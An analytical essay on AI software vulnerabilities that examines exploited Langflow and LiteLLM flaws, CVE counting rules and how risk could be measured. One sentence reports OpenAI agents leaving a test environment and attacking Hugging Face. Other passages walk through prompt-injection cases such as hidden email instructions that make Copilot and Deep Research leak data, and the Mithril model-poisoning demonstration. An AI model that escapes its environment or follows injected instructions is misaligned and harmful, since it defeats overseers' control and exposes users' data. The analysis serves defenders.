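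VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks through two other Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. According to Garrity, the attackers collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other machines. A follow-up, *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026), describes how two attackers targeted Langflow in different ways.

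Kaspersky reports that an advanced persistent threat (APT) group used a Langflow flaw in the second quarter of 2026, and calls this one of the first cases of such a group exploiting AI technology. APT groups are skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets over a long time, often on behalf of a state. Kaspersky doesn't name the group, any state behind it or the flaw, so we can't tell whether this attack overlaps with the others.

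Attackers don't necessarily prefer the flaw with the highest severity score. Sysdig watched one operator try two flaws on the same Langflow server in the same week. CVE-2026-33017 has a score of 9.3, and CVE-2026-55255, which lets a logged-in user run another user's workflow, has a score of 9.9. The operator worked hard on the lower-scored flaw and sent only two requests for the other. This makes sense for an attacker with no account on the server, since only the lower-scored flaw works without one.

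GTIG has also confirmed attacks through CVE-2025-3248, the older Langflow flaw that let strangers run code. In total, attackers have used or tried to use five Langflow flaws that these sources identify by CVE number, about 4% of the 121 CVEs Expel tracks for the product.

### LiteLLM and CISA's catalogue

CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in LiteLLM's function for testing MCP servers, is also one of the few that GTIG has confirmed as exploited, according to Help Net Security.

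LiteLLM's users also faced an attack in March 2026 that didn't depend on a mistake in LiteLLM's own code. According to *LangChain, Langflow, LiteLLM* (2026), a post on a personal blog, a group called TeamPCP used a poisoned security scanner to get into the system that publishes LiteLLM's packages. The group then released a version containing malware that stole credentials. People were downloading the package 3.4 million times a day.

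Expel lists CVE-2026-33634 under LiteLLM, but the CVE record is about malicious code in Trivy, a security scanner. Someone searching the CVE list for LiteLLM flaws could easily miss it.

CISA's catalogue includes some of these flaws. CISA added CVE-2026-33017 on 25 March, according to Expel, about a week after Sysdig saw the first attacks. It added LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271 on 8 June, according to the security company Brandefense. But when Garrity published his findings, the catalogue still did not include either of the two Langflow flaws that attackers had used against VulnCheck's decoys.

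Such gaps are common for other software too. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its decoys. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61, so a company that repaired only what CISA lists would have left the other 49 open. CISA's catalogue helps companies find flaws to fix urgently, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many AI flaws attackers use.

### How AI software compares with other software

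Attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws, whether or not they are AI-related. GTIG's figure for 2026 is one exploited flaw in every 431 disclosed, or 0.23%. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year is 1.4%, about six times as high.

Most of that gap comes from VulnCheck recording more exploited flaws, about 83 a month compared with GTIG's 18. The rest comes from the number of CVEs in the comparison, because GTIG's period includes July and August, when especially many were disclosed.

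VulnCheck's 1.4% is the number of flaws added to the exploited list divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. Many of the exploited flaws had records from earlier years, so the figure isn't a share of the year's CVEs. It indicates whether attacks are keeping up with disclosures, but it doesn't give the probability that attackers will use a new flaw.

Going by GTIG's figures, attackers seem to use about the same share of flaws in AI software as in software overall. If "a handful" means three to eight flaws, they have used 0.14 to 0.39% of the AI flaws GTIG tracked, compared with 0.23% for all software.

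VulnCheck's figures suggest that attackers exploit a somewhat higher share of AI flaws than of software flaws overall. GTIG's average pace for January to August implies that about 1,130 AI flaws were disclosed in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's 28 exploited flaws are 2.5% of that, compared with 1.4% for all software. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may define AI products differently.

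VulnCheck may also be better at detecting attacks on AI software. Its decoys recorded attacks using 36% of the exploited AI flaws but 11% of the exploited flaws in other products. Either VulnCheck has set up its decoys to suit AI products, or attackers attack AI servers more indiscriminately.

Flaws in AI products are still a small share of those attackers use. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, accounted for a third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, or about 165, roughly six times as many as AI products. Most of the content management flaws involved WordPress add-ons.

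#### Are attacks keeping up with disclosures?

The number of exploited flaws is growing more slowly than the number of CVEs. VulnCheck added 10% more flaws to its list of exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. Its ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

GTIG found faster growth in attacks. It recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. The number it rated high risk rose from 28 to 75, a fourfold increase in the monthly average. The percentage of CVEs that attackers exploit can therefore fall while the problem grows, because new CVEs that no attacker exploits also lower the percentage.

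Among Kaspersky's own customers, however, the number of Windows users who encountered exploits fell slightly in the second quarter of 2026, to the lowest level in 18 months, and the number of Linux users who encountered them also fell. These figures count affected users and the other two count flaws, so both trends could be real. Attackers might be using more flaws against fewer people, for example by concentrating on company servers.

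### Flaws that AI found

Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck counted, or 1.3%. Most of the 14 are in ordinary software, such as Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing platform Ghost. OpenClaw is the only agent platform among the affected products. Attackers have used one of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

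Garrity compares the 1.3% of AI-found flaws that attackers have used with the 1.4% for all software, and sees no sign that attackers favour AI-found flaws. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 1.3% is a true share of a fixed group of flaws, while the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws.

A closer comparison is with all CVEs that attackers used soon after publication. VulnCheck added about 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 to its list within 31 days of publication, or roughly 0.6% of the approximately 35,000 published. Attackers used AI-found flaws at about twice that rate. However, some of the AI-found flaws had probably been public for longer than 31 days, and many are in widely used products that attract attackers anyway. The rate for AI-found flaws also rests on only 14 cases, so allowing for chance, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2%. The data are too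 limited to show whether attackers use AI-found flaws more or less often than others.

GTIG's main example is CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that the research agent Hacktron AI discovered in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including cryptominers. GTIG calls attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator and not yet an established trend, although Help Net Security's headline on the research presents such flaws as the ones attackers want.

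The choice of product probably explains this case better. Remote access software gives an intruder a way into many of a company's computers, so attackers would want a flaw in it no matter who found it. Kaspersky's list of flaws used in recent APT attacks includes both CVE-2026-1731 and an older BeyondTrust flaw, CVE-2024-12356.

### Time from disclosure to attack

It is unclear whether attackers are getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the median that Lbath and colleagues measured has stayed at 2 to 5 days since 2022.

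The two medians cover different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw added to its list during the period, however old. Of the 495 flaws, 148 (30%) had been public for more than a year before the evidence appeared, and 55 of those for more than four years. Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, so their median can't exceed 90 days. They also measure the time until CISA's listing, which can come after the first attack, as it did for Langflow.

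A median like VulnCheck's can fall even if attackers work no faster. Suppose attackers start using 100 flaws in one year, 40 a week after publication and 60 two years after. The median is two years. If they start using 60 after a week and 40 after two years the following year, the median drops to a week, although attackers were no faster with either kind of flaw.

Something similar probably explains part of VulnCheck's result. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196). The share they used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The median must therefore have dropped largely because, among flaws that had been public for more than a month, attackers used relatively fewer very old ones. That matters to companies that take months to install updates, but it isn't evidence that attackers now exploit new flaws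 faster.

Lbath and colleagues also cite figures from Google's security firm Mandiant, which measures the time from a patch's release to the first observed attack. Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, which means that on average the first observed attack came before the patch. Most of this fall happened before AI systems could find flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused most of it.

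Laboratory tests suggest that attackers could exploit flaws faster than they do. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for web browsers within hours of being given the public patches, and GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox. Yet in 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, up from 1 to 2 days in earlier years. To explain the lack of change in the records, Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping with the extra flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogues capture.

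### Attacks that the lists miss

Most flaws in agent platforms are less than two years old, and evidence of attacks can take that long to appear. The current figures for exploited flaws in AI software will therefore rise even if no new flaws are found. Some of the exploits Kaspersky detects most often on Windows still target Microsoft Office flaws from 2017.

The lists also depend on who looks for attacks. Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialise in WordPress security, were the first to report attacks on 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. If similar specialists watched agent platforms as closely, the lists might well include more flaws in those platforms.

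Decoys are good at catching attackers who scan the whole internet and try every server they find, but they are unlikely to catch someone who attacks only one company's servers. An APT group may avoid mass scanning because using a flaw widely makes defenders more likely to notice.

Attacks on AI coding tools are even harder to detect. A decoy server detects attackers who connect to it, but the attacks on Claude Code and Cursor start when a programmer opens a malicious project or an agent reads malicious text. The attacker's command then runs on a laptop through a tool that normally runs commands, so it may be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. None of the 18 AI products on VulnCheck's list is a mainstream coding assistant such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot. That could mean that attackers rarely use flaws in these assistants, or that the attacks go unrecognised.

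Some of the evidence overstates how many flaws attackers use. A request to a decoy shows that somebody tried to exploit a flaw, but not that anyone has succeeded against a real company. Kaspersky found that most write-ups of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange and SharePoint during the second quarter of 2026 were AI-generated fakes. They came with polished exploit code for flaws that didn't exist, and some also contained unrelated malware. Kaspersky doesn't report similar fakes for AI products, but a count that accepts demonstration code as evidence could include such fakes unless somebody runs the code first.

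## Which AI security problems never get a CVE?

Some AI security problems have no CVE number because they fall outside the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Others fit the definition, but the company that could publish a record chooses not to, or nobody asks for one. CISA and VulnCheck list exploited flaws by CVE number, so attacks that use these problems appear on neither list.

### What the rules cover

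The CVE Program doesn't exclude AI. Its definition of a vulnerability includes "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a product's security policy, even if the maker never wrote that policy down. In principle, then, a model's behaviour can qualify even if there is no coding mistake.

More specific rules, in force since 25 August 2026, exclude many AI problems or leave them to the CNA's judgement. In this table, "must" means required, "should" means recommended and "may" means optional.

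| Problem | Whether a CNA assigns a number |
| --- | --- |
| A flaw that nobody has fixed yet | Should |
| A flaw that could do significant harm, or that requires someone besides the supplier to act or assess the risk | Should |
| A way around a defence that is imperfect by nature | Should not, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw |
| A default setting that lets an attacker straight in | Should, but may decline if the setting is well documented and widely known |
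| A well-understood change that an authorised user made to the default settings | Should not |
| A general-purpose program that someone wrote to be malicious | Must not |
| A legitimate product that someone has made malicious | May |
| A flaw in a product that was never publicly available | Should not |

The CVE Program doesn't apply new rules to old decisions. The August version added guidance on default settings and ways around defences, so totals from before and after it may follow slightly different criteria.

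The CVE Program has spent years working out how to apply its rules to AI. At a workshop for CNAs in October 2024, Erick Galinkin raised the possibility of assigning a CVE when a language model violates an explicit or implicit security policy (CVE Program, 2024). He also discussed models that write vulnerable code, and emphasised that CVEs are meant to hold whoever provides the code accountable.

That December, a board member called for clear limits on CVE assignments for AI, because outside organisations might otherwise set them (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024). By the following spring, the Program's AI working group had a first draft of a playbook and a proposal for AI tags on CVE records (CVE Program, 2025). Such tags would make AI-related CVEs much easier to count.

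By October 2025 the CVE Board was reviewing a draft of the playbook, which covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the working group's view that most problems arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves.

Discussion at the CVE Program's July 2026 public forum on AI was mostly about the volume of AI-found flaws. Some participants named prompt attacks and data leakage as new risks, but participants reached no clear consensus on the scope of wider changes to the Program (CVE Program, 2026).

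### Flaws in hosted services

Most people use AI through services such as ChatGPT, which run on the provider's computers. The provider can fix a flaw for everyone at once, without users installing anything. Providers are advised, but not required, to publish a CVE record if the flaw could have done significant harm, and they usually judge the harm themselves.

In 2025 the security company Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send a user's private data to an attacker, if the user had connected the agent to Gmail. Radware reported the flaw in June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware made it public in September under the name ShadowLeak, and it has no CVE number.

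Keller's *No CVE, no problem?* gives another example from ChatGPT, a group of seven issues that attackers might have used to obtain personal data. He says such issues typically get no CVE because they concern the system's behaviour rather than a separate defect that someone can patch. The flaw that let read-only users pin messages in Open WebUI does have a CVE, because people install Open WebUI themselves and need to know which version to avoid.

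Some providers do publish CVEs for flaws they fix on their own servers. In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVEs for cloud flaws that require no action from customers, and Google later adopted a similar policy. The CVE Program's board discussed whether other organizations that assign CVEs, known as CNAs, might misunderstand what this required of them.

CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a record because of Microsoft's policy. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a critical score of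 9.3 and fixed it on its own servers.

The Copilot and ChatGPT flaws both let an email make the assistant leak data, but only the Copilot flaw has a CVE. CNAs must tag records that concern only hosted services, so analysts can count the hosted-service flaws that providers disclose this way, but they can't count the ones that providers fix without a record.

### The dispute over prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its maker's rules, for example by explaining how to build a weapon. The user usually writes it, whereas a prompt injection comes from an outsider. Both can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to resist more of these attacks, but they usually can't name a version that fully fixes the problem.

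A security problem can get a CVE even if it has no fix, but people disagree about whether there is a vulnerability to record.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It says that a model almost never fails at its intended function in a way that violates security, and that a CVE for a particular model would almost never help its users fix anything. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to trick it, copy its behaviour or extract its training data, so a CVE for one model would only describe risks that all models share.

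NVIDIA compares the model to a database in a SQL injection attack. The database runs the malicious query as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. Similarly, a model that follows a malicious prompt is processing text as it always does, so any CVE should go to the application that failed to restrict access to the model or control its output.

NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The comparison with SQL injection also has a weakness, because developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input separately, but language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions apart from data. Application developers may therefore be unable to remove the cause, even if they are the right people to hold responsible.

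Whether prompt injection warrants a CVE depends on what the product allows the injected text to do. In CVE-2024-3303, an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's task list) on the code-hosting platform GitLab. GitLab's access rules should have prevented this, so the injected text crossed a security boundary.

CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists affected version ranges for the GitLab flaw, as it would for an ordinary software flaw. The ranges end before 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so GitLab's customers can see exactly which versions are safe from this attack. Developers can often block the damage by limiting what the model can read or where it can send data, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

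Prompt injection has its own CWE code, CWE-1427. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* (2024). People who record such a flaw can now label the injection itself, though they may still choose an older code that describes its consequence.

NVIDIA's position is closer to this view than its title suggests, because it accepts CVEs for applications. According to Keller, the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar early conclusion. In its view, a prompt injection that only evades a detector generally shouldn't get a CVE, but one that produces a classic weakness, such as exposing personal data, can.

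The August 2026 rules fit that distinction. A model's safety training and filters are imperfect defences, so most jailbreaks don't qualify for a CVE. But the rules make an exception for a "fundamentally ineffective" defence, so a researcher who showed that a filter stopped almost nothing could reasonably request one.

Another rule applies when several products are vulnerable because they rely on the same outside functionality. A CNA must give each product its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and a single number for all of them if there isn't. If no application can use a language model safely, as the most pessimistic view of prompt injection holds, then the rule taken literally would lead to one CVE covering thousands of products.

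A test based on security boundaries seems better than either extreme because it follows the CVE Program's own definition and gives developers something specific to fix. But it leaves out some harm. For example, an injected instruction could make an assistant omit the most important warning from a contract summary. No private data leaks and the assistant takes no action, so a CNA might see no security policy violation, even though the reader may sign the contract because the warning is missing.

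#### How companies apply the distinction

Vendors and bug bounty programmes mostly reward findings with a clear effect on security. Google's bounty programme for AI products, which began in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product leak private data or take unauthorised actions, but not for jailbreaks. GitLab learned of its private-issue flaw through a HackerOne bounty programme. But a bounty doesn't guarantee a CVE, because the company can pay the finder and fix a hosted service without publishing anything.

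Companies still reach different conclusions about similar attacks. GitHub acknowledged that prompt injection could make Copilot CLI download and run malware, but called this a known issue without significant risk. By contrast, one CVE from September 2026 covers a product that revealed its hidden system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Many security staff would consider the malware more serious. A system prompt matters for security mainly if it contains secrets or the product relies on users not knowing it.

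In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also gained some influence over which flaws get a CVE number. The CVE Program made both companies temporary CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), letting them assign numbers to flaws their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months.

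Participants in the pilot must have a person validate each finding. They must not assign a CVE number if outsiders could reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to security. This should keep some trivial flaws found by AI out of the totals. The pilot's terms have no special rule for prompt injection, so they don't settle how the two companies should treat attacks on their own chatbots.

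A model's behaviour can also cause harm without a human attacker. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A count of flaws does not include such incidents.

### Poisoned models and malicious packages

An attacker can also publish a harmful model or program for people to download. CNAs must not assign CVEs to general-purpose malware, because a malicious program that works as its author intended has no flaw to fix. They may assign one if somebody has tampered with a legitimate product. However, the CVE record related to the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 covers the security scanner Trivy, not the poisoned LiteLLM package.

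Poisoned models are harder to recognise because the file may contain no malicious code. In 2023 Mithril Security altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name much like the original developer's. Mithril did this as a demonstration, but a criminal could use the same method to spread propaganda or make a coding model recommend unsafe code.

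NVIDIA considers deliberate poisoning the one case in which a model itself might deserve a CVE. For example, an attacker might train an image classifier to give the wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. Unlike a general weakness to trick prompts, poisoning affects a particular file that a CVE record could identify and users could replace. NVIDIA still thinks that checking where models and training data come from would usually work better. Those checks would also help with poisoned models that nobody has identified yet, which a CVE can't do.

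Some model files contain malicious code that runs when a program loads them. NVIDIA would assign the CVE to the software that loads the file unsafely. That makes sense for repairs, since one fix to the software can protect against every such file. But a thousand malicious files exploiting the same flaw would add only one CVE to the count, or none if the flaw already had one.

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* warns that attacks on models can stay hidden for long periods because most security tools are designed for software that behaves predictably. This may partly explain why Maugeri found few adversarial flaws in the CVE list.

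### Insecure settings

Whether an insecure setting should get a CVE depends on who chose it. The owners of the more than 113,000 exposed Ollama servers had probably changed the default or made the servers reachable some other way. A CNA shouldn't assign a CVE for that if the consequences are well understood. Even if Ollama received a CVE for having no login, all of those servers would add only one record to the count.

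Langflow's default settings reportedly gave any visitor administrator access. This case is less clear-cut, because two careful CNAs could disagree about whether the setting was well enough known and documented to justify not assigning a CVE.

The rules also advise that if a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that there was one. Agent platforms could therefore gain CVEs as their developers tighten old settings, so the count could rise while security improves.

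### Applications that AI writes for one person

AI coding tools let people without programming experience make software for themselves, such as an expense tracker or a form for a school event, and they may abandon it after a week. A CNA shouldn't assign a CVE to flaws in an application that was never publicly available. Flaws in an application on the public web could get one, but hardly anyone would request a CVE for a program with a single user.

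A 2025 case gives some idea of how many flaws CVE counts leave out. Researchers examined 1,645 web applications built with Lovable, a service that creates applications from written descriptions. In 170 of them, about 10%, the database permissions were loose enough for strangers to access data such as users' names and email addresses. These flaws led to a single record, CVE-2025-48757, which attributes the problem to Lovable's platform.

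Lovable disputes the record, saying each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. If Lovable is right, the flaws belong to 170 separate applications, few of which would ever have a CVE or a security advisory. Galinkin's principle of holding the code's provider accountable doesn't resolve who is responsible, because Lovable's AI wrote the code and the customer published it.

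Georgia Tech's count of AI-written flaws also misses these applications, because it starts from published advisories. It can include a mistake that an AI tool made in a well-known open-source library, but not the same mistake in thousands of personal applications. Many of these applications hold little of value, so counting all their flaws would exaggerate the danger. But a few hold customers' addresses or medical details, and their owners may not know to check the permissions.

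### Proposals for reporting flaws in models

Well before AI agents became common, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* examined what would happen, from discovery through response, if flaws in machine-learning algorithms and individual models received CVE numbers. It found no clear line of communication between the academics who study flaws in algorithms and the people who run systems that use them. A CVE number would do little good if no one who received it knew how to respond.

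Other researchers have proposed a separate process for machine-learning flaws. Developers would document what each model is for and what it should not do, as a baseline for judging reports. An automated system would help reproduce the reported flaw, and an independent panel would settle disputes between the developer and the finder. The panel could also consider common uses that the developer hadn't planned for, so a developer couldn't dismiss every report by describing its model's purpose narrowly.

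An independent panel would address a weakness of the CVE system, which is that a product's maker often decides first whether the product has a flaw. But the panel would need enough authority to make developers cooperate, because a company that already fixes flaws in its hosted services without publishing a record has little reason to submit voluntarily to outside judgement.

Palo Alto Networks suggests that companies share information about attacks on AI through a dedicated centre, an AI-ISAC, and that the CVE Program add standards for AI. Companies might share details with the centre that they wouldn't publish, but there would still be no public count of these attacks.

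Keller points to the AI Vulnerability Database, which is developing categories for failures at different stages of an AI system's development. Until a common standard exists, he advises companies to keep their own lists of AI weaknesses and to use shared categories, such as OWASP's. He expects that vendors will never patch some of these weaknesses, so companies will have to limit the damage themselves, for instance by restricting which tools an agent may use.

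Any register of model flaws would need information that a CVE record doesn't require. A model's response to the same prompt varies, so a useful report would state how often the attack worked, on which model version, and with which tools and permissions. If an injected instruction succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and the developer's next version reduced that to 2, the register should record the improvement without marking the flaw as fixed. Someone would also have to repeat the test after each update, because providers can change a hosted model at any time.

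## Can a vulnerability count measure risk, and what would do better?

People who treat the rising counts as a warning have evidence beyond the totals. Girnus and colleagues point out that AI-related CVEs grew faster than CVEs overall in 2025, and that the growth came from LLM tools, MCP servers and older machine-learning software, not from one company's audit. They also cite severe flaws in newer products and the many outdated AI servers they found in scans to be open to the internet. They conclude that organisations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it.

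When a developer publishes a flaw along with a fix, owners who update their software become safer, but those who never update become less safe because attackers can now read about the flaw too. A rising count therefore means more risk for people who install software and never update it.

According to APNIC, however, FIRST's forecasters found that the number of new CVEs had grown a lot, while the number of flaws that attackers already use, or probably soon will, had stayed about the same.

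*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) defines a CVE as "actionable" if CISA lists it as exploited or EPSS gives it more than a 10% chance of exploitation. Two issuers, GitHub and VulnCheck, accounted for most of the unexpected growth in CVEs. Between the first four months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, GitHub's output rose from 785 records to 4,313, and VulnCheck's from 26 to 837. Gamblin forecast that GitHub would issue 7,773 more in the rest of 2026, 47 of them actionable (0.6%), and that VulnCheck would issue 3,027 more, 22 of them actionable (0.7%).

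The comparison has some weak points. Help Net Security reports that the share of urgent flaws held steady, while APNIC reports that their number stayed flat. They can't both be right when the total is growing. All CVEs rose by 32% between January and April, so a steady share would mean about a third more urgent flaws. Gamblin also took his exploitation data on 1 May, which gave attackers only days or weeks to use the flaws published in April. He expected GitHub's backfilling to level off and forecast 5,784 CVEs for October, but Lbath and colleagues counted nearly three times as many. Better cataloguing is a good explanation for the spring increase, but it may not fully explain the autumn count.

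Garrity reaches a similar conclusion from VulnCheck's records of attacks. He thinks AI-assisted discovery is overhyped and calls its impact so far "real but modest".

The two sides mostly accept each other's numbers, but they disagree about whether finding flaws depletes the supply and whether attackers will later exploit the new ones.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

A high vulnerability count this year means safer software in a few years if software contains a limited number of flaws and developers fix the ones people find. But if the supply of flaws is practically endless, each new record mostly gives attackers an idea for another attack.

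Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, took the second possibility seriously in 2004. He imagined a researcher who finds a flaw and can either disclose it or keep quiet. Disclosure leads to attacks on machines whose owners are slow to install the fix, at a cost of C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless somebody else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is an attacker, who uses it secretly at a cost of C_priv until it becomes public, and then C_pub follows anyway. If p is the probability of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected cost only when:

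p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do as much harm as the public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when rediscovery is more likely than not. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the probability of rediscovery would take nearly 12 years to reach 50%.

Rescorla then looked for signs that the stock was shrinking, using 1,391 flaws from a public database. Together, they suggested that people found half of any stock in about two and a half years at best. But when he followed flaws introduced in the same year, he found a clear decline for only one year out of four. He couldn't rule out that there was no depletion at all, in which case p is close to zero and disclosure does only harm. If depletion is real but slow, whether disclosure is worthwhile depends on how much we prefer a later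 loss to an earlier one. With annual discount rates of 3 to 12%, his figures imply that disclosure is worthwhile if secret attacks would do at least 12 to 52% as much damage as public ones.

This argument depends mostly on the probability of rediscovery. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question needed more study.

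AI has probably strengthened Simon's objection. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could find flaws that an AI system had already found. They could find most of them, though never all in a single run, and using several different models helped. The test supplied the faulty files, so a real search would be harder. Lbath and colleagues report that three parties found the same PHP flaw within six weeks in October 2026, and that attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. Under Rescorla's own formula, a higher chance of rediscovery favours disclosure. Automatic updates, which Claude Code uses, also favour disclosure because they leave few machines vulnerable to the attacks that follow it.

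Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, challenged the other half of Rescorla's case. They thought his database was unreliable about when flaws first appeared, so they traced flaws through the version history of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws that had been there from the start fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Using a model, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of these original flaws. The decline was slow, however, and might partly reflect fewer people looking for flaws, which the researchers couldn't adjust for.

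In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. The data ended in 2020, six years before Mozilla's engineers used AI to find hundreds more bugs in Firefox. When one method finds few new bugs in a program, there may still be many that a better method would find.

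New code also adds hidden flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this increase alongside the decrease as people find flaws or remove old code. In the model, the discovery rate is proportional to the number of flaws still hidden, and AI multiplies that rate.

Suppose a product gains 100 new flaws a year and people find 10% of its hidden flaws each year. The number of hidden flaws settles at 1,000, and people find 100 a year. If AI then makes discovery five times as fast, people start finding flaws at a rate of 500 a year. That rate falls as hidden flaws become scarcer, until 200 remain and people are again finding 100 a year. The annual count has risen and returned to its original level, while the number of hidden flaws has fallen by 80%.

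Now suppose hurried development also triples the supply of new flaws to 300 a year. The stock of hidden flaws settles at 600, with 300 found each year. The annual count is three times what it was at the start, although the product has 40% fewer hidden flaws.

Agent platforms probably resemble the second example more than the first, because their developers add code quickly. In older software, Lbath and colleagues see no sign yet that vulnerabilities are running out in the code they could date. I don't expect the counts for agent platforms to fall soon, but a continued rise would not prove that those platforms are getting worse.

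### Will attacks follow later?

Garrity says it is too early to tell, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw long after it is published. The fair test is to compare how many CVEs from each half-year were exploited within the same length of time after publication. One month after publication, the CVEs from early 2026 looked much like those of previous years. If attackers have exploited far more of them than usual by mid-2028, the people who read the count as a warning will have been right.

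Even a count of exploited CVEs can rise without a change in what attackers do. In Garrity's data, the count rises steeply from 2024 onwards, mainly because companies that specialise in WordPress began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in its add-ons.

### The count as a sample

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) explains why the people who maintain vulnerability databases distrust statistics based on them. Christey worked on CVE at MITRE, and Martin worked on a rival database. The paper describes four kinds of bias, all of which affect counts of AI-related CVEs.

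Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine. In August 2008, one person with a simple method for finding a single type of flaw caused the largest spike in reported flaws of that type for years. Publication bias comes from what researchers choose to reveal. A prominent researcher of industrial control systems stopped publishing the flaws he found because they gave his new business an advantage, so the statistics no longer included them even though they were still in the equipment.

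Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in counting, as when one database groups ten flaws under a single identifier and another gives each flaw its own. Measurement bias covers mistakes in checking and scoring. For instance, a vague report often gets the worst possible score, so careless reporting can make a product look more dangerous.

A constant bias would barely distort a trend, because it would affect every year equally. But in 2026 the finders of vulnerabilities, their tools, the CVE issuers' habits and the rules all changed at once. Christey and Martin, writing when less was changing, thought accurate statistics were possible but very difficult.

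### From a count to a risk

The usual way to express risk is as an expected loss:

Expected loss per year = exposed systems × yearly probability of a successful attack on each × average loss per attack

This formula doesn't include the number of CVEs. That number can affect the probability, but an attacker needs only one way in, so eighty minor flaws may matter less than a single serious one. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

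| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE records | 80, all minor | 1 |
| Exposed systems | 20,000 | 5,000 open servers |
| Yearly probability of a successful attack on each | 0.5% | 20% |
| Average loss per attack | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $100,000 | $3,000,000 |

Product B has one-eightieth as many records as Product A but thirty times the expected loss. If its owners put a login in front of 4,500 of the 5,000 servers, the expected loss falls to $300,000, but its record count doesn't change. If Product A turns out to hold medical files and each attack costs $50,000, its expected loss rises to $5 million and it becomes the riskier product. If researchers find 20 more minor flaws in Product A and everyone installs the fixes, its count rises even though its risk falls slightly.

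The formula is a simplification. Attackers prefer flaws with many exposed targets, so the first two numbers aren't independent. An average also hides the difference between a few break-ins every week and one attacker who takes over all 5,000 servers in a night.

#### Counting exposed servers

Outsiders can measure exposure more easily than the other two quantities. Girnus and colleagues used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to examine over 313,000 servers. Nearly 230,000 of them had run Ollama at some point, but only about 113,000 answered well enough to confirm it. Counting all 230,000 instead of only the confirmed servers roughly doubles any estimate of risk.

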